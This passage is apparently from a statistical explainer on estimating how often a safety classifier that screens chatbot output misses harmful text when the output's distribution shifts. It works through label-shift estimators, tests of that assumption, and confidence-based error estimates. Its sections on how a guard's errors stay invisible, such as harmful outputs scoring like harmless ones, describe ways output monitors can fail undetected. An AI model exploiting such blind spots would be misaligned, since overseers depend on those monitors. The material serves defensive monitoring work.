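The process stops when the guess no longer changes. The guard from the earlier example gives only two scores, 0.1 and 0.9, and is perfectly calibrated on human comments, half of which are harmful. It gives 0.1 to 8,000 machine texts and 0.9 to 2,000. The guess starts at 50%, falls to 26.0%, 18.2%, 15.3% and 13.9%, and eventually settles at 12.5%. As in that example, the harmful share is 26% if the calibration curve is unchanged and 12.5% under label shift.

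The final value is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the prevalence that makes the observed scores most probable if label shift holds. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that the log-likelihood is concave, so it has no lower peaks where the process could stop.

Unlike BBSE, this method needs scores that are calibrated on the source data. Suppose the same guard is overconfident and gives 0.99 and 0.01 to the texts that should get 0.9 and 0.1. The estimate then settles at 19.4% instead of 12.5%, although the guard sorts the texts exactly as before. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) analyses a classifier of this kind and shows that the error is proportional to the change in prevalence. The error is zero only when the scores are calibrated or prevalence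 hasn't changed.

Deployers can do this calibration with their old labels. The usual choice for neural networks is temperature scaling, but Alexandari and colleagues found that it often left the average probability for a class too high or too low, even on data like the calibration set. They got better results by adding a correction for each class. With two classes, the result is a standard technique called Platt scaling:

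$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha z+\beta)}}$$

Here $z$ is the guard's raw score, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are parameters fitted to the old labels. Temperature scaling has no $\beta$, so it can make scores more or less extreme but can't shift them all in one direction. Alexandari and colleagues also recommend setting $\pi_{\text{old}}$ to the average calibrated score on the old data instead of the share of harmful labels. Otherwise the estimate can show a change in prevalence when nothing has changed.

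They compared the methods on images with simulated label shift. The table gives results for a strong shift in CIFAR-10, a set of everyday images in ten classes. Each figure is the median squared error in the weights, multiplied by 10,000. Each run used 8,000 labelled and 8,000 unlabelled images. BBSE and its regularised variant, described below, used the classifier's probabilities.

| Method | No calibration | Temperature scaling | With class corrections |
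|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 79.5 | 69.3 | 2.2 |
| BBSE | 9.2 | 9.1 | 10.4 |
| Regularised BBSE | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.3 |

The likelihood method went from by far the worst without calibration to by far the best with class corrections. On a harder dataset with 100 classes, however, regularised BBSE had a slightly lower error when the shift was mild and there were 10,000 images.

Garg, Wu and colleagues explain that the likelihood method can do so much better than BBSE because it uses the full scores, not just the verdicts. They prove that it converges to the true share if the scores are calibrated and the confusion matrix calculated from them is invertible. They also show that reducing scores to verdicts is a crude form of calibration. When they gave the likelihood method only the verdicts, its error was about the same as BBSE's, but with the full scores its squared error was 2 to 10 times lower.

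Deployers should therefore recalibrate a guard on human text before using the likelihood method, especially since Liu and colleagues found most recent guards overconfident. However, both groups simulated shift by resampling images within each class, so label shift held exactly. Their results show which method is most precise under that assumption, but deployers can't assume it holds for a guard on machine text.

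### Small samples and uncertainty

With few labels, the estimated confusion matrix can be close to non-invertible by chance, and the estimated weights can then be wildly wrong. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, address this by pulling the estimate towards "no change". They write each weight as 1 plus a change, collect the changes in $\theta$ and minimise

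$$\lVert\hat{\mathbf{C}}\theta-\hat{b}\rVert+\Delta\,\lVert\theta\rVert$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{C}}$ is the confusion matrix weighted by the old class shares, and $\hat{b}$ is the change in the shares of the verdicts. The first term is small when $\theta$ explains that change. The second penalizes large shifts, with $\Delta$ reflecting how far off the estimated confusion matrix could be.

The final weights are $\hat{w}=1+\lambda\hat{\theta}$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The method sets $\lambda$ to 0, which keeps the old class shares, when there is too little target data for the size of shift one wants to guard against. In experiments with few target samples, applying the weights only in part improved accuracy by at least 10% over using them fully or not at all. The method's guarantee requires no minimum number of labels. Its bound is tighter by a factor that grows with the number of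 classes, so a guard with only two classes gains little from the tighter bound. An estimate of "no change" from a small batch may come from the penalty rather than the data.

All these methods return a single number. In *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, Kimura (2025) instead treats both the confusion matrix and the new class shares as uncertain and calculates a range of plausible values for each share. The method also links similar classes, so the estimate for a rare class can use data from a related one. This could help a guard with many overlapping categories, such as hate and harassment. With only two classes, the main benefit is that the range includes the uncertainty in the old error rates, which was the main source of uncertainty in the earlier example with 2,000 harmless comments.

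### Correcting scores and thresholds

Once a deployer has an estimate of the new prevalence, $\pi_{\text{new}}$, they can correct the guard's scores without retraining it. Step 1 of the likelihood method already does this, and the calculation is easier to follow in odds:

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

If prevalence falls from 50% to 20%, the odds of harm at every score fall to a quarter of what they were, so a score of 0.7 becomes 0.37. To flag every text that is more likely than not to be harmful, the deployer can either correct the scores and keep the threshold at 0.5, or leave the scores alone and raise the threshold to 0.8. Both flag the same texts, because the correction doesn't change their order.

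The threshold for flagging text should also depend on how bad each kind of error is. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to flag any text with at least a 10% chance of being harmful. At a prevalence of 20%, that means flagging text with an uncorrected score of about 0.31 or higher.

Label shift doesn't change the FNR or FPR at a given threshold, so a deployer who has promised to miss no more than 4% of harmful texts can leave the threshold where it is. If harmful text has become rarer, raising the threshold would reduce the total number of errors but increase the FNR.

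When label shift holds, the correction can improve accuracy. Alexandari and colleagues tested it on retinal scans, of which 73% were healthy in the source data and 50% in the target data. Correcting the probabilities raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points without calibration, and by 3.8 points after calibration with class corrections on 500 labelled scans.

### When the guard has failed

Zhang and Ren's self-harm detector shows what happens when label shift doesn't hold. On human posts it had an FNR of 3.97% and an FPR of 1.77%, and on machine paraphrases of the same posts these rates were 30.15% and 1.87%. Suppose half of the texts are harmful, before and after paraphrasing. The flag rate on human text is

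$$0.5\times 96.03\% + 0.5\times 1.77\% = 48.9\%$$

and on the paraphrases it is

$$0.5\times 69.85\% + 0.5\times 1.87\% = 35.9\%$$

A deployer who knows only the old error rates would calculate

$$\hat\pi = \frac{35.86\%-1.77\%}{1-0.0397-0.0177} = 36.2\%$$

They would conclude that harmful text had become less common, when in fact the detector had stopped detecting much of it. The table compares this conclusion with the truth for 10,000 paraphrased texts and repeats the calculation for a prevalence of 10%.

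| | 50% harmful: truth | 50% harmful: deployer's estimate | 10% harmful: truth | 10% harmful: deployer's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged texts | 3,586 | 3,586 | 867 | 867 |
| Prevalence | 50% | 36.2% | 10% | 7.3% |
| FNR | 30.15% | 3.97% | 30.15% | 3.97% |
| Missed harmful texts | 1,508 | 144 | 302 | 29 |
| False alarms | 94 | 113 | 168 | 164 |

In both cases the deployer underestimates the misses by a factor of about ten. The deployer's figures add up exactly to the observed number of flags, so nothing in the calculation looks wrong.

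A confidence interval wouldn't help, because it accounts only for sampling error. With 4,000 human posts and 4,000 paraphrases, as in Zhang and Ren's experiment, the 95% interval for the first estimate would run from about 34.5% to 37.8%.

Correcting the scores to match the estimated share of 36.2% would make matters worse. If the scores were calibrated at 50% prevalence, a deployer who wanted to flag texts more likely than not to be harmful would raise the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.64. The detector already misses 30% of harmful texts at 0.5, and a higher threshold can only add to the misses. Lipton and colleagues recommend their approach as one of the first things to try even when label shift doesn't hold. That may be reasonable for someone who can measure whether the corrected classifier is more accurate, but a deployer needs labels to do so.

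The mistake is possible because a single threshold gives one equation with one unknown, the prevalence of harmful text. For this guard, any flag rate between 1.77% (the FPR) and 96.03% (1 − FNR) corresponds to some prevalence between 0 and 100%, and so fits label shift. If half the texts were harmful and the guard missed 98% of them, the flag rate would be about 1.9%, and the estimated prevalence would be about 0.1%. The estimate falls as the guard misses more harmful text. A second threshold would add another equation, which might contradict the first.

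A flag rate outside the range is a warning. In Zhang and Ren's production logs, the detector flagged about 106 of 20,000 texts, or 0.53%. With an FPR of 1.77%, it should have flagged about 354 even if none had been harmful. The gap between 106 and 354 is too large to be due to chance, and the estimated prevalence is −1.3%. A deployer who saw this estimate would know that the old FPR no longer applied, but not that the FNR had risen to 64%. If their software replaced negative estimates with zero, it would report that the logs contained no self-harm.

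A rise in false alarms makes the estimated prevalence too high. In Shen, Wu and colleagues' comparison of generators, Perspective had an FPR of 18.5% and an FNR of about 6% on text from GPT-3.5, and an FPR of 53.7% and an FNR of about 2% on text from GPT-4. Suppose a deployer had measured the error rates on GPT-3.5's text and then switched to GPT-4, with 10% of the texts hateful both times. The flag rate would rise from 26% to 58%, and the estimated prevalence would be 52%. The deployer might then spend weeks trying to make the chatbot less hateful, even though it was only swearing more.

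Some recent work allows for both kinds of change at once. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, studied detectors that often mistook AI-generated images for real ones when the images came from an unfamiliar generator. This resembles the self-harm detector's failure, with many more misses and few extra false alarms. They show that the best correction to the raw score of an image $x$ is the sum of two terms:

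$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x\mid\text{fake})}{p_{\text{old}}(x\mid\text{fake})} \;+\; \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

The first term reflects the change in what fake images look like, and the second reflects the change in how common they are. Yang and colleagues assume that the first term is roughly the same for all fake images, so one constant can correct every score. This can't be exactly true if the new images cover the same range as the old ones, because both distributions must sum to 1. Even so, the correction substantially improved accuracy on several benchmarks. One version needs no labels because it chooses the constant from the shape of the new score distribution. That would probably be harder for a guard, because when only 1% of texts are harmful, their scores barely affect the shape. The constant also combines both terms,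 so it can lead to a better threshold without showing whether prevalence or the guard's FNR has changed.

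## Checking whether the label-shift assumption holds

With a single threshold, nearly any flag rate is consistent with label shift, because some prevalence would produce it. Sorting the scores into three or more bins makes the assumption testable. The share of scores in each bin gives a separate estimate of the overall prevalence, and under label shift these estimates must agree, apart from sampling error.

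### Three bins and one unknown

Suppose a deployer sorts scores into low, middle and high bins. If $h_b$ is the share of old harmful texts in bin $b$, $g_b$ the share of old harmless texts and $r_b$ the share of machine texts, label shift requires

$$r_b = \pi\,h_b + (1-\pi)\,g_b \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat\pi_b = \frac{r_b-g_b}{h_b-g_b}$$

| Score bin | Old harmful texts | Old harmless texts | Machine texts | Implied prevalence |
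|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4% | 90% | 78.0% | 14% |
| Middle | 16% | 8% | 14.4% | 80% |
| High | 80% | 2% | 7.6% | 7% |

In this example, no single prevalence fits all three bins, so the label-shift assumption can't hold. Of the machine texts, 20% are harmful, and the guard now scores these lower than before. 30% of their scores are now in the low bin, 40% in the middle bin and 30% in the high bin, while harmless texts score as before. If the guard flags only the high bin, its FNR has risen from 20% to 70%. A deployer who looked only at that bin would conclude that 7% of the texts were harmful and that the FNR was still 20%.

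Three bins give two independent equations for one unknown, because the three shares add up to 100%. The extra equation makes it possible to test the assumption. A single flag rate is equivalent to two bins and gives only one equation, so it leaves none for the test. If a guard sorts texts into several kinds of harm, the test needs more bins than the guard has classes. A guard with three classes that returns only a verdict gives two independent equations for two unknown shares, so the deployer needs the guard's scores to test the assumption.

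Garg and colleagues point out in their comparison of label-shift methods that the equation must hold at every possible score, so one could use hundreds of bins. But narrow bins contain few texts, so their implied prevalences vary a lot by chance. The middle bin's implied prevalence is already unreliable, because the shares of harmful and harmless texts that fall in that bin differ by only 8 percentage points. An error of 1 point in the bin's observed share would shift its implied prevalence by 12.5 points.

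### From disagreement to a p-value

Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, turned this idea into a test that needs no labels on the new data. It uses the whole score distribution instead of bins. Their method requires only a weaker form of label shift, in which the texts themselves may change as long as the scores within each class keep the same distribution. The test measures the misfit $T$ between the new scores and the best-fitting mixture of the two old distributions:

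$$T=\min_{0\le p\le 1}\;\max_s\,\bigl|\,p\,F_1(s)+(1-p)\,F_0(s)-F_{\text{target}}(s)\,\bigr|$$

Here $F_1(s)$ and $F_0(s)$ are the shares of old harmful and old harmless texts that score at or below $s$, and $F_{\text{target}}(s)$ is the same share for the machine texts. The distance is the one from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, but the old prevalence no longer matters, because the procedure can choose any $p$. The p-value comes from simulation:

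1. Find the best-fitting prevalence and record the misfit.
2. Simulate new data in which label shift is true at that prevalence. This means drawing old harmful texts, old harmless texts and machine texts, each in the same number as in the real data.
3. Fit the prevalence again on the simulated data and record the misfit.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of simulated misfits at least as large as the real one.

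(The last line of the published algorithm has the inequality the other way round, which looks like a misprint.)

In the three-bin example, the best fit is a prevalence of 10.7%, which predicts shares of 80.8%, 8.9% and 10.4%. The largest gap between the predicted and observed cumulative shares is 2.8 percentage points. With 1,000 texts of each kind, chance alone would produce a gap above about 1.1 points only 5% of the time, so the p-value is far below 0.001.

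Step 2 redraws the old labelled texts as well as the machine texts, which matters when machine text is plentiful. With 100,000 machine texts but still only 1,000 old texts of each class, a test that treated the old shares as exact would reject label shift for any misfit above about 0.09 points. Errors in the old shares alone typically cause a misfit of about 0.3 points, so this test would reject label shift about 80% of the time even when the assumption held.

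Vaz and colleagues tried their test on simulated scores, with a prevalence of 20% in the old data and 60% in the new. When the assumption held, the test rejected it about 5% of the time, as intended. It usually detected changes in the scores of one class, with an exception described below. However, conditions were favourable because both classes were common.

The test is much weaker when harm is rare. If only 1% of the machine texts in the three-bin example were harmful, the implied prevalences would be 0.7%, 4% and 0.4%. These differ by the same ratios as before, but the misfit shrinks to 0.14 points. To have a 50% chance of detecting it, the deployer would need about 67,000 old harmless comments and as many machine texts, even though the FNR has risen from 20% to 70%.

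A small change among harmless texts has a larger effect on the test. Suppose harmful texts score as before, but 2% of harmless texts move from the low bin to the middle one. At a prevalence of 1%, the misfit is 0.9 points, nearly seven times as large. Yet the error rates of a guard that flags only the high bin don't change. Machine text differs from human comments in so many ways that, with enough data, the test will probably reject label shift for most guards. The deployer then knows not to trust the label-shift estimate of prevalence, but still doesn't know whether the FNR has changed.

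### What a perfect fit can hide

The test can also pass when the guard has failed badly. Suppose a fraction $\delta$ of harmful texts comes to score exactly as harmless texts do, and the rest score as before. The new distribution of harmful scores is then

$$f_1^{\text{new}}(s) = (1-\delta)\,f_1(s)+\delta\,f_0(s)$$

Substituting this into the formula for all scores gives

$$\begin{aligned}p(s) &= \pi\,f_1^{\text{new}}(s)+(1-\pi)\,f_0(s)\\ &= \pi(1-\delta)\,f_1(s)+\bigl[1-\pi(1-\delta)\bigr]\,f_0(s)\end{aligned}$$

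Label shift would produce the same result if prevalence had fallen to $\pi(1-\delta)$. The equality holds at every score, so the misfit is zero apart from sampling error, however many bins or texts the deployer uses.

If half of the harmful texts in the three-bin example score like harmless ones, the bins contain 47%, 12% and 41% of the harmful texts, and 81.4%, 8.8% and 9.8% of all machine-written texts. Each bin implies a prevalence of exactly 10%, but the true prevalence is 20%, and the FNR has risen from 20% to 59%.

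The two examples differ in how the guard fails. The test can detect harmful texts that the guard gives middling scores, because no mixture of the old scores has so many in the middle of the scale. It can't detect harmful texts that the guard scores just like harmless ones, such as politely worded harassment or a new coded insult. A well-filtered chatbot's remaining harmful outputs may well be of this kind. In Zhang and Ren's paraphrasing experiment, the self-harm detector's FNR rose from 4% to 30%. That would happen if about 28% of the harmful posts came to score just like harmless ones, and the misfit test would then find nothing.

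The test can also miss a rise in false alarms. If some harmless texts start to score exactly like harmful ones, perhaps because the chatbot swears, the scores look as if harmful texts had become more common. Vaz and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which every new text scores like an old harmful one, whatever its label. Their test then fits a prevalence of 100% and finds no misfit. In their simulations, the test's power dropped in exactly this case.

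A deployer who could put an upper bound on how far the scores had drifted could at least bound the error in the estimated share of harmful texts. Suppose harmful texts used to average 0.80 and harmless ones 0.10, and the average for harmful texts has fallen by 0.14. That drop is a fifth of the original gap between the two averages, so an estimate based on average scores is a fifth too low, at 8% instead of 10%. In *Learning to Test*, Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2026) relied on a similar assumption to test whether physical systems such as power grids remain stable. When they deliberately violated it, their decisions stayed correct as long as the violation was smaller than the safety margin. A guard's scores don't show how large the violation is, so the deployer would need other evidence to bound it.

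### Comparing two classifiers' estimates

Wu and Resnick use a second classifier, which may recognise harm that the first misses, to choose between assuming label shift and assuming a stable calibration curve. The deployer scores a set of labelled comments and the new texts with both classifiers. Each classifier then gives two estimates of prevalence, one under each assumption. If the two classifiers' estimates agree under only one assumption, that assumption is more plausible.

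Comparing two guards' prevalence estimates can reveal some failures that the misfit test can't. Suppose 20% of the machine texts are harmful, and half of those harmful texts score like harmless ones on the first guard, but only a fifth do on the second. Both guards pass the misfit test. Assuming label shift, the estimated prevalence is 10% from the first guard's scores and 16% from the second's, so the assumption must be wrong for at least one of them.

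Wu and Resnick's study of news comments from 2022 accidentally included a version of this check. They took the same number of comments on each story from Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube, so that a platform wouldn't look more toxic just because controversial stories drew more comments there. They estimated that 12.93% of comments were toxic on YouTube, 9.39% on Twitter/X and 7.75% on Reddit.

The calibration curves differed slightly between platforms, but on all three, fewer than half of the comments with a score of 0.5 were toxic. Adding up the raw scores as if they were probabilities therefore gave estimates that were far too high.

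When Perspective changed in May 2022, its old and new versions served as the two classifiers. The estimates that assumed a stable curve barely changed, while those that assumed label shift dropped sharply. But two versions of one product are hardly independent, and the comparison also assumes that toxicity stayed about the same from one week to the next. A deployer can avoid needing that assumption by running both guards on the same machine-written texts.

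Agreement between two guards' prevalence estimates is still weak evidence for the assumption behind them. Two guards trained on the same comments may miss the same texts and so agree on a prevalence that is too low. When the classifiers are weak, the comparison also favours the assumption of a stable calibration curve. Under that assumption, a guard whose scores carried no information would always return the old prevalence, so two such guards would agree perfectly. In the earlier simulation, a weak classifier estimated a prevalence of 24% when the true figure was 60%, and a second classifier of the same kind would have given much the same estimate. Wu and Resnick list the lack of guidance on choosing an assumption as the biggest limitation of their work.

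### Allowing a few features to change

If label shift fails, a weaker assumption may still hold. Suppose a chatbot swears far more than the old commenters did, often harmlessly. The guard wrongly flags harmless texts more often when they contain swearing, so its overall FPR rises and label shift fails. But label shift might still hold separately among texts with swearing and texts without it.

In the example below, the deployer has 10,000 old comments. Of the 1,000 with swearing, 500 were harmful, and so were 500 of the 9,000 without.

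| | With swearing | Without swearing | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNR on old comments | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| FPR on old comments | 40% | 2% | 4.1% |
| Machine texts | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged machine texts | 2,275 | 178 | 2,453 |
| Estimated prevalence | 10% | 2% | 24.5% |

Applying the ordinary label-shift formula to all the texts at once gives an estimate that 24.5% are harmful. Applying it separately to texts with and without swearing gives 500 harmful texts with swearing and 100 without, or 6% overall. If the error rates within each group haven't changed, 6% is correct, and the deployer can also calculate that the guard's overall FNR has fallen to 7.5% and its FPR has risen to 20.2%. This requires no labels on machine text, because software can detect swearing.

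Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, call the general assumption sparse joint shift. A few features may change together with the label, but everything else about a text must keep the same distribution once one knows those features and the label:

$$p_{\text{new}}(\text{rest}\mid\text{chosen features},\,y)=p_{\text{old}}(\text{rest}\mid\text{chosen features},\,y)$$

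Chen and colleagues' method, SEES, can be used without specifying in advance which features have changed. It searches for weights that depend on the label and only a few features, and that make the old data resemble the new data as closely as possible. If it selects no features, the weights depend only on the label, as in ordinary label shift. SEES then applies the weights to the classifier's known errors on the old data to estimate its accuracy on the new data.

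SEES was tested on COVID-19 test records altered to raise the share of positive results from 40% to 80% among older people and to 50% among younger people. It correctly identified age as the feature that had changed. It estimated the change in accuracy at 16.7 percentage points, close to the true 15.5. The label-shift method BBSE gave 26.3 points, and a method that assumes covariate shift gave 1.6.

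SEES also handled real differences between places and years well. On three datasets about employment, income and insurance, the typical error of one version was 1.7 to 2.9 points, compared with 2.1 to 5.2 for BBSE. A second version, for discrete features, did slightly worse than BBSE on the insurance data. When only prevalence changed, both versions were slightly less accurate than BBSE. Their errors also often grew as more features shifted.

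These datasets are tables with columns such as age, whereas a deployer would first have to turn texts into features. Chen and colleagues prove that unlabelled data can determine the new distribution only if the unchanged features still distinguish the classes well enough, a condition that rules out shifts in more than half of the features. Machine text is often longer, more repetitive and more positive than human comments, so the shift may not be confined to a few features.

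Finding the right features is also difficult. Tasche (2023) shows in *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* that sparse joint shift extends the confusion-matrix approach. But *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) calls identifying suitable features an open problem when theory doesn't supply them, and questions the two brute-force searches that Chen and colleagues suggest.

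*A generalized approach to label shift* (Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2025) avoids the search by having the user name the features. The method then estimates how the prevalence depends on those features in the new data, again without new labels. It can find changes that cancel out overall. In the paper's example, the prevalence of a disease rises from 40% to 50% among older people and falls from 20% to 10% among younger people. If the two groups are the same size, the overall prevalence stays at 30%, and a method that estimates only this figure finds no change.

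Loosening the assumption further can leave the answer undetermined. Under factorizable joint shift, the frequency of each combination of text and label is multiplied by one factor that depends on the text and another that depends on the label. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (Tasche, 2022) shows that unlabelled data can't fully determine such a shift without further assumptions. Under sparse joint shift, a change in error rates can still be mistaken for a change in prevalence. If half of the harmful texts without swearing start to score like harmless texts without swearing, the estimated prevalence of harmful text in that group halves.

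### Tests that need labels on the new text

With some labels on machine text, a deployer can test label shift directly. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2022) presents DetectShift, a set of tests that includes one for whether the texts within each class have changed. This test measures how much the old and new texts differ after subtracting the change in prevalence. It then repeatedly shuffles the "old" and "new" tags, separately within the harmful and harmless texts, and measures the difference each time. If shuffling rarely produces a difference as large as the real one, the deployer can reject the label-shift assumption.

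Maia Polo and colleagues tried this on Amazon food reviews, where they changed only the mix of ratings. The test correctly found no change in the reviews within each rating, while their other tests detected the change in the mix. They acknowledge that needing labelled target data is a limitation. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) also needs such labels, but they can arrive one at a time. It is meant for people who already have a proposed correction, for example from a regulator, and want to confirm it as the labels come in.

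The assumption is hard to check for a guard, again because harm is rare. At a prevalence of 1%, a random sample of 1,000 labelled machine texts contains about 10 harmful ones, too few to show anything but a drastic change in how the guard scores harmful texts. With a few hundred harmful texts, the deployer could directly count how many the guard misses. DetectShift would then mainly help the deployer decide whether to trust label-shift estimates on later batches from the same chatbot.

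## Estimating errors from the classifier's own confidence

A deployer who doubts that label shift holds can instead treat each of the guard's scores as the probability that the text is harmful, and use the scores to estimate the misses and false alarms on machine text. This estimate is right only if the guard is calibrated on machine text. Every method needs some assumption, and the scores alone can't show whether this one holds. Several methods use the old labels to correct for poor calibration.

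### Adding up the scores

If 100 texts each have a 5% chance of being harmful, about five of them will be. In the same way, the scores of all the machine texts add up to the expected number of harmful ones, and the scores of the passed texts add up to the expected number of misses. The estimated error rates are

$$\widehat{\text{FNR}}=\frac{\sum_{\text{passed}} s_i}{\sum_{\text{all}} s_i}\qquad\qquad \widehat{\text{FPR}}=\frac{\sum_{\text{flagged}} (1-s_i)}{\sum_{\text{all}} (1-s_i)}$$

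Suppose a guard gives 900 machine-written texts a score of 0.02 and another 100 a score of 0.95, and flags only the second group. We would expect it to miss 900 × 0.02 = 18 harmful texts and catch 100 × 0.95 = 95. The estimated FNR is 18 / (18 + 95), or about 16%.

If 6% of the low-scoring texts are actually harmful, the guard misses 54 texts instead of 18, and the FNR is 54 out of 149, or about 36%. The table shows how the error rates change with the harmful share of the low-scoring group while the scores stay the same.

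| Harmful share of low-scoring texts | Misses | FNR | FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 8.7% | 0.6% | 98.6% |
| 2% (as scored) | 18 | 15.9% | 0.6% | 97.7% |
| 6% | 54 | 36.2% | 0.6% | 94.1% |
| 10% | 90 | 48.6% | 0.6% | 90.5% |

The FNR is so sensitive because the low-scoring group is large. If the harmful share of the flagged texts were also off by 4 points (91% instead of 95%), the estimated FNR would rise only from 15.9% to 16.5%.

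The problem gets worse when harm is rarer. In the running example, 4 of the 9,726 passed outputs are harmful, so a calibrated guard would give them all an average score of 0.0004. If the guard never gave a score below 0.01, its scores would imply at least 97 misses and an FNR of about 50%, when the true rate is 4%. Someone who uses the guard only to flag texts would not notice the difference between 0.01 and 0.0004.

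Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, derived confidence intervals for the simplest estimate of this kind, which takes a classifier's average confidence as its accuracy. In their simulations of covariate shift, this estimate often beat more complex methods, but the best method varied greatly from case to case. In the 900/100 example, a similar interval for the number of misses would run from about 10 to 26, far below the 54 that the guard misses if 6% of the low-scoring texts are harmful.

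### Correcting for overconfidence

Most research in this area estimates accuracy, not the FNR or FPR, from the classifier's confidence in its own verdict, which the expected calibration error also uses. A calibrated classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy, so it can serve as the estimate. But neural networks are often overconfident, which makes the estimate too high.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed a correction called difference of confidences (DoC). It assumes that the classifier is overconfident by the same amount on old and new data, so that any fall in confidence matches the fall in accuracy:

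$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{new}}=\text{acc}_{\text{old}}-\left(\text{conf}_{\text{old}}-\text{conf}_{\text{new}}\right)$$

For example, a guard might be right about 90% of old comments with an average confidence of 94%, and have an average confidence of 90% on machine text. Taken at face value, this confidence implies that accuracy is still 90%. DoC subtracts the four-point drop in confidence from the old accuracy, which gives an estimate of 86%. A second version estimates how much accuracy falls for a given drop in confidence, rather than assuming that both fall by equal amounts. It does this by fitting a regression to labelled datasets that have been artificially altered, for example by blurring images.

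Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed alongside their impossibility result, replaces the average with a count:

1. On the old data, find the confidence level $t$ for which the share of texts below it equals the classifier's error rate.
2. On the new data, count the share of texts below $t$. This is the estimated error rate.

The guard in the example gets 10% of old comments wrong. If 10% of all the old comments have a confidence below 0.70, then $t$ is 0.70. If 16% of the machine texts fall below 0.70, the estimated accuracy is 84%. The texts below $t$ don't have to be the ones the guard gets wrong, as long as the number of texts below $t$ matches the number of errors. ATC doesn't need calibrated scores either. If every score becomes more extreme but the order of confidence stays the same, $t$ moves with the scores and the estimate doesn't change.

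Garg and colleagues analysed ATC in a simplified setting with two features. One always indicates the right class, and the other is only correlated with it in the old data, as swearing might be with toxicity. ATC estimates accuracy correctly when that correlation weakens or strengthens, but overestimates it when the clearest examples of a class disappear. That could easily happen with a filtered chatbot, because filtering removes the most obvious insults first.

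### How large the errors are

Garg and colleagues tested these methods on two text datasets and many image datasets. Both text classifiers were versions of DistilBERT, a small language model. The table gives each method's average error in estimating accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling on the old data. The last column covers images of new subtypes of familiar classes of living things.

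| Method | Civil Comments (toxicity) | Amazon reviews | ImageNet, natural shifts | New subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 11.0 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 26.1 |
| Difference of confidences | 11.0 | 2.3 | 5.8 | 25.7 |
| ATC | 7.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 14.5 |

ATC's estimates had the lowest error in every column, but they were still off by 7 points on toxicity, where people wrote both the old and the new comments, and by twice as much on new subtypes. Machine text has a new style and may also contain new kinds of harm.

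Guillory and colleagues tested DoC on six natural variants of ImageNet, a large image collection, with 12 types of neural network. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 23 points. Using average confidence reduced the error to 9.2 points, DoC to 7.2 and the regression version to 5.0. They also tried to predict accuracy from measures of the distance between old and new images, including the maximum mean discrepancy used in shift tests, but none did better than average confidence. A measure of how much the data have changed is therefore a poor guide to how much worse the classifier has become.

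They also tested photographs that other researchers had chosen because a classifier got them wrong. Even the regression version was off by 39 points on these photographs, or 29 when they fitted it to natural shifts instead of artificial ones. The harmful outputs of a filtered chatbot are selected in a similar way, so a guard's confidence may be just as misleading on them.

Accuracy also barely reflects misses when harm is rare. In the running example, a rise in the FNR from 4% to 20% lowers accuracy by less than 0.2 points. That drop is about a tenth of ATC's estimation error on Amazon reviews, its best result on text.

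### Separate estimates for misses and false alarms

To estimate the FNR and FPR, a deployer can apply the same methods separately to flagged and passed texts. Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, first estimate the harmful share $P$ of the flagged texts and the harmless share $N$ of the passed ones. With $n_{\text{flagged}}$ and $n_{\text{passed}}$ texts in the two groups, the FNR follows:

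$$\widehat{\text{FNR}}=\frac{n_{\text{passed}}(1-N)}{n_{\text{passed}}(1-N)+n_{\text{flagged}}P}$$

In the plain method, $P$ and $1-N$ are average scores. The separate version of DoC corrects each average by the gap observed in the old data. The separate version of ATC learns one confidence threshold for flagged texts and another for passed ones.

Suppose that in the 900/100 example, 6% of the passed comments in the old data were harmful although their average score was 0.02. The separate version of DoC would apply the same 4-point correction to the passed machine texts and get the correct FNR of 36%. But if the scores on the old comments were calibrated and the error is new, DoC would make no correction and the estimate would stay at 16%. The corrections can account for calibration errors that the guard already made on human text, but not for those that began with machine text.

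Flühmann and colleagues tested the methods on three large collections of chest X-rays, training classifiers on one collection and applying them to the others. Estimates of accuracy were off by less than 1 point on average within a collection and by about 5 points across collections. The plain method did much worse on recall (one minus the FNR) and failed badly on precision. The separate version of ATC performed best across collections.

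When only the prevalence of a disease changed, from 38% to values between 5% and 95%, every method did poorly. The true false negative rate stayed constant, as it must under label shift, but the estimates that treat flagged and passed texts separately moved with prevalence. These estimates assume that the harmful share of each group can be estimated from scores and old labels, which is close to assuming a stable calibration curve. The cruder versions, which ignore this split and treat recall as if it were accuracy, estimated recall better but precision worse. A deployer therefore has to decide whether prevalence has changed before choosing a method.

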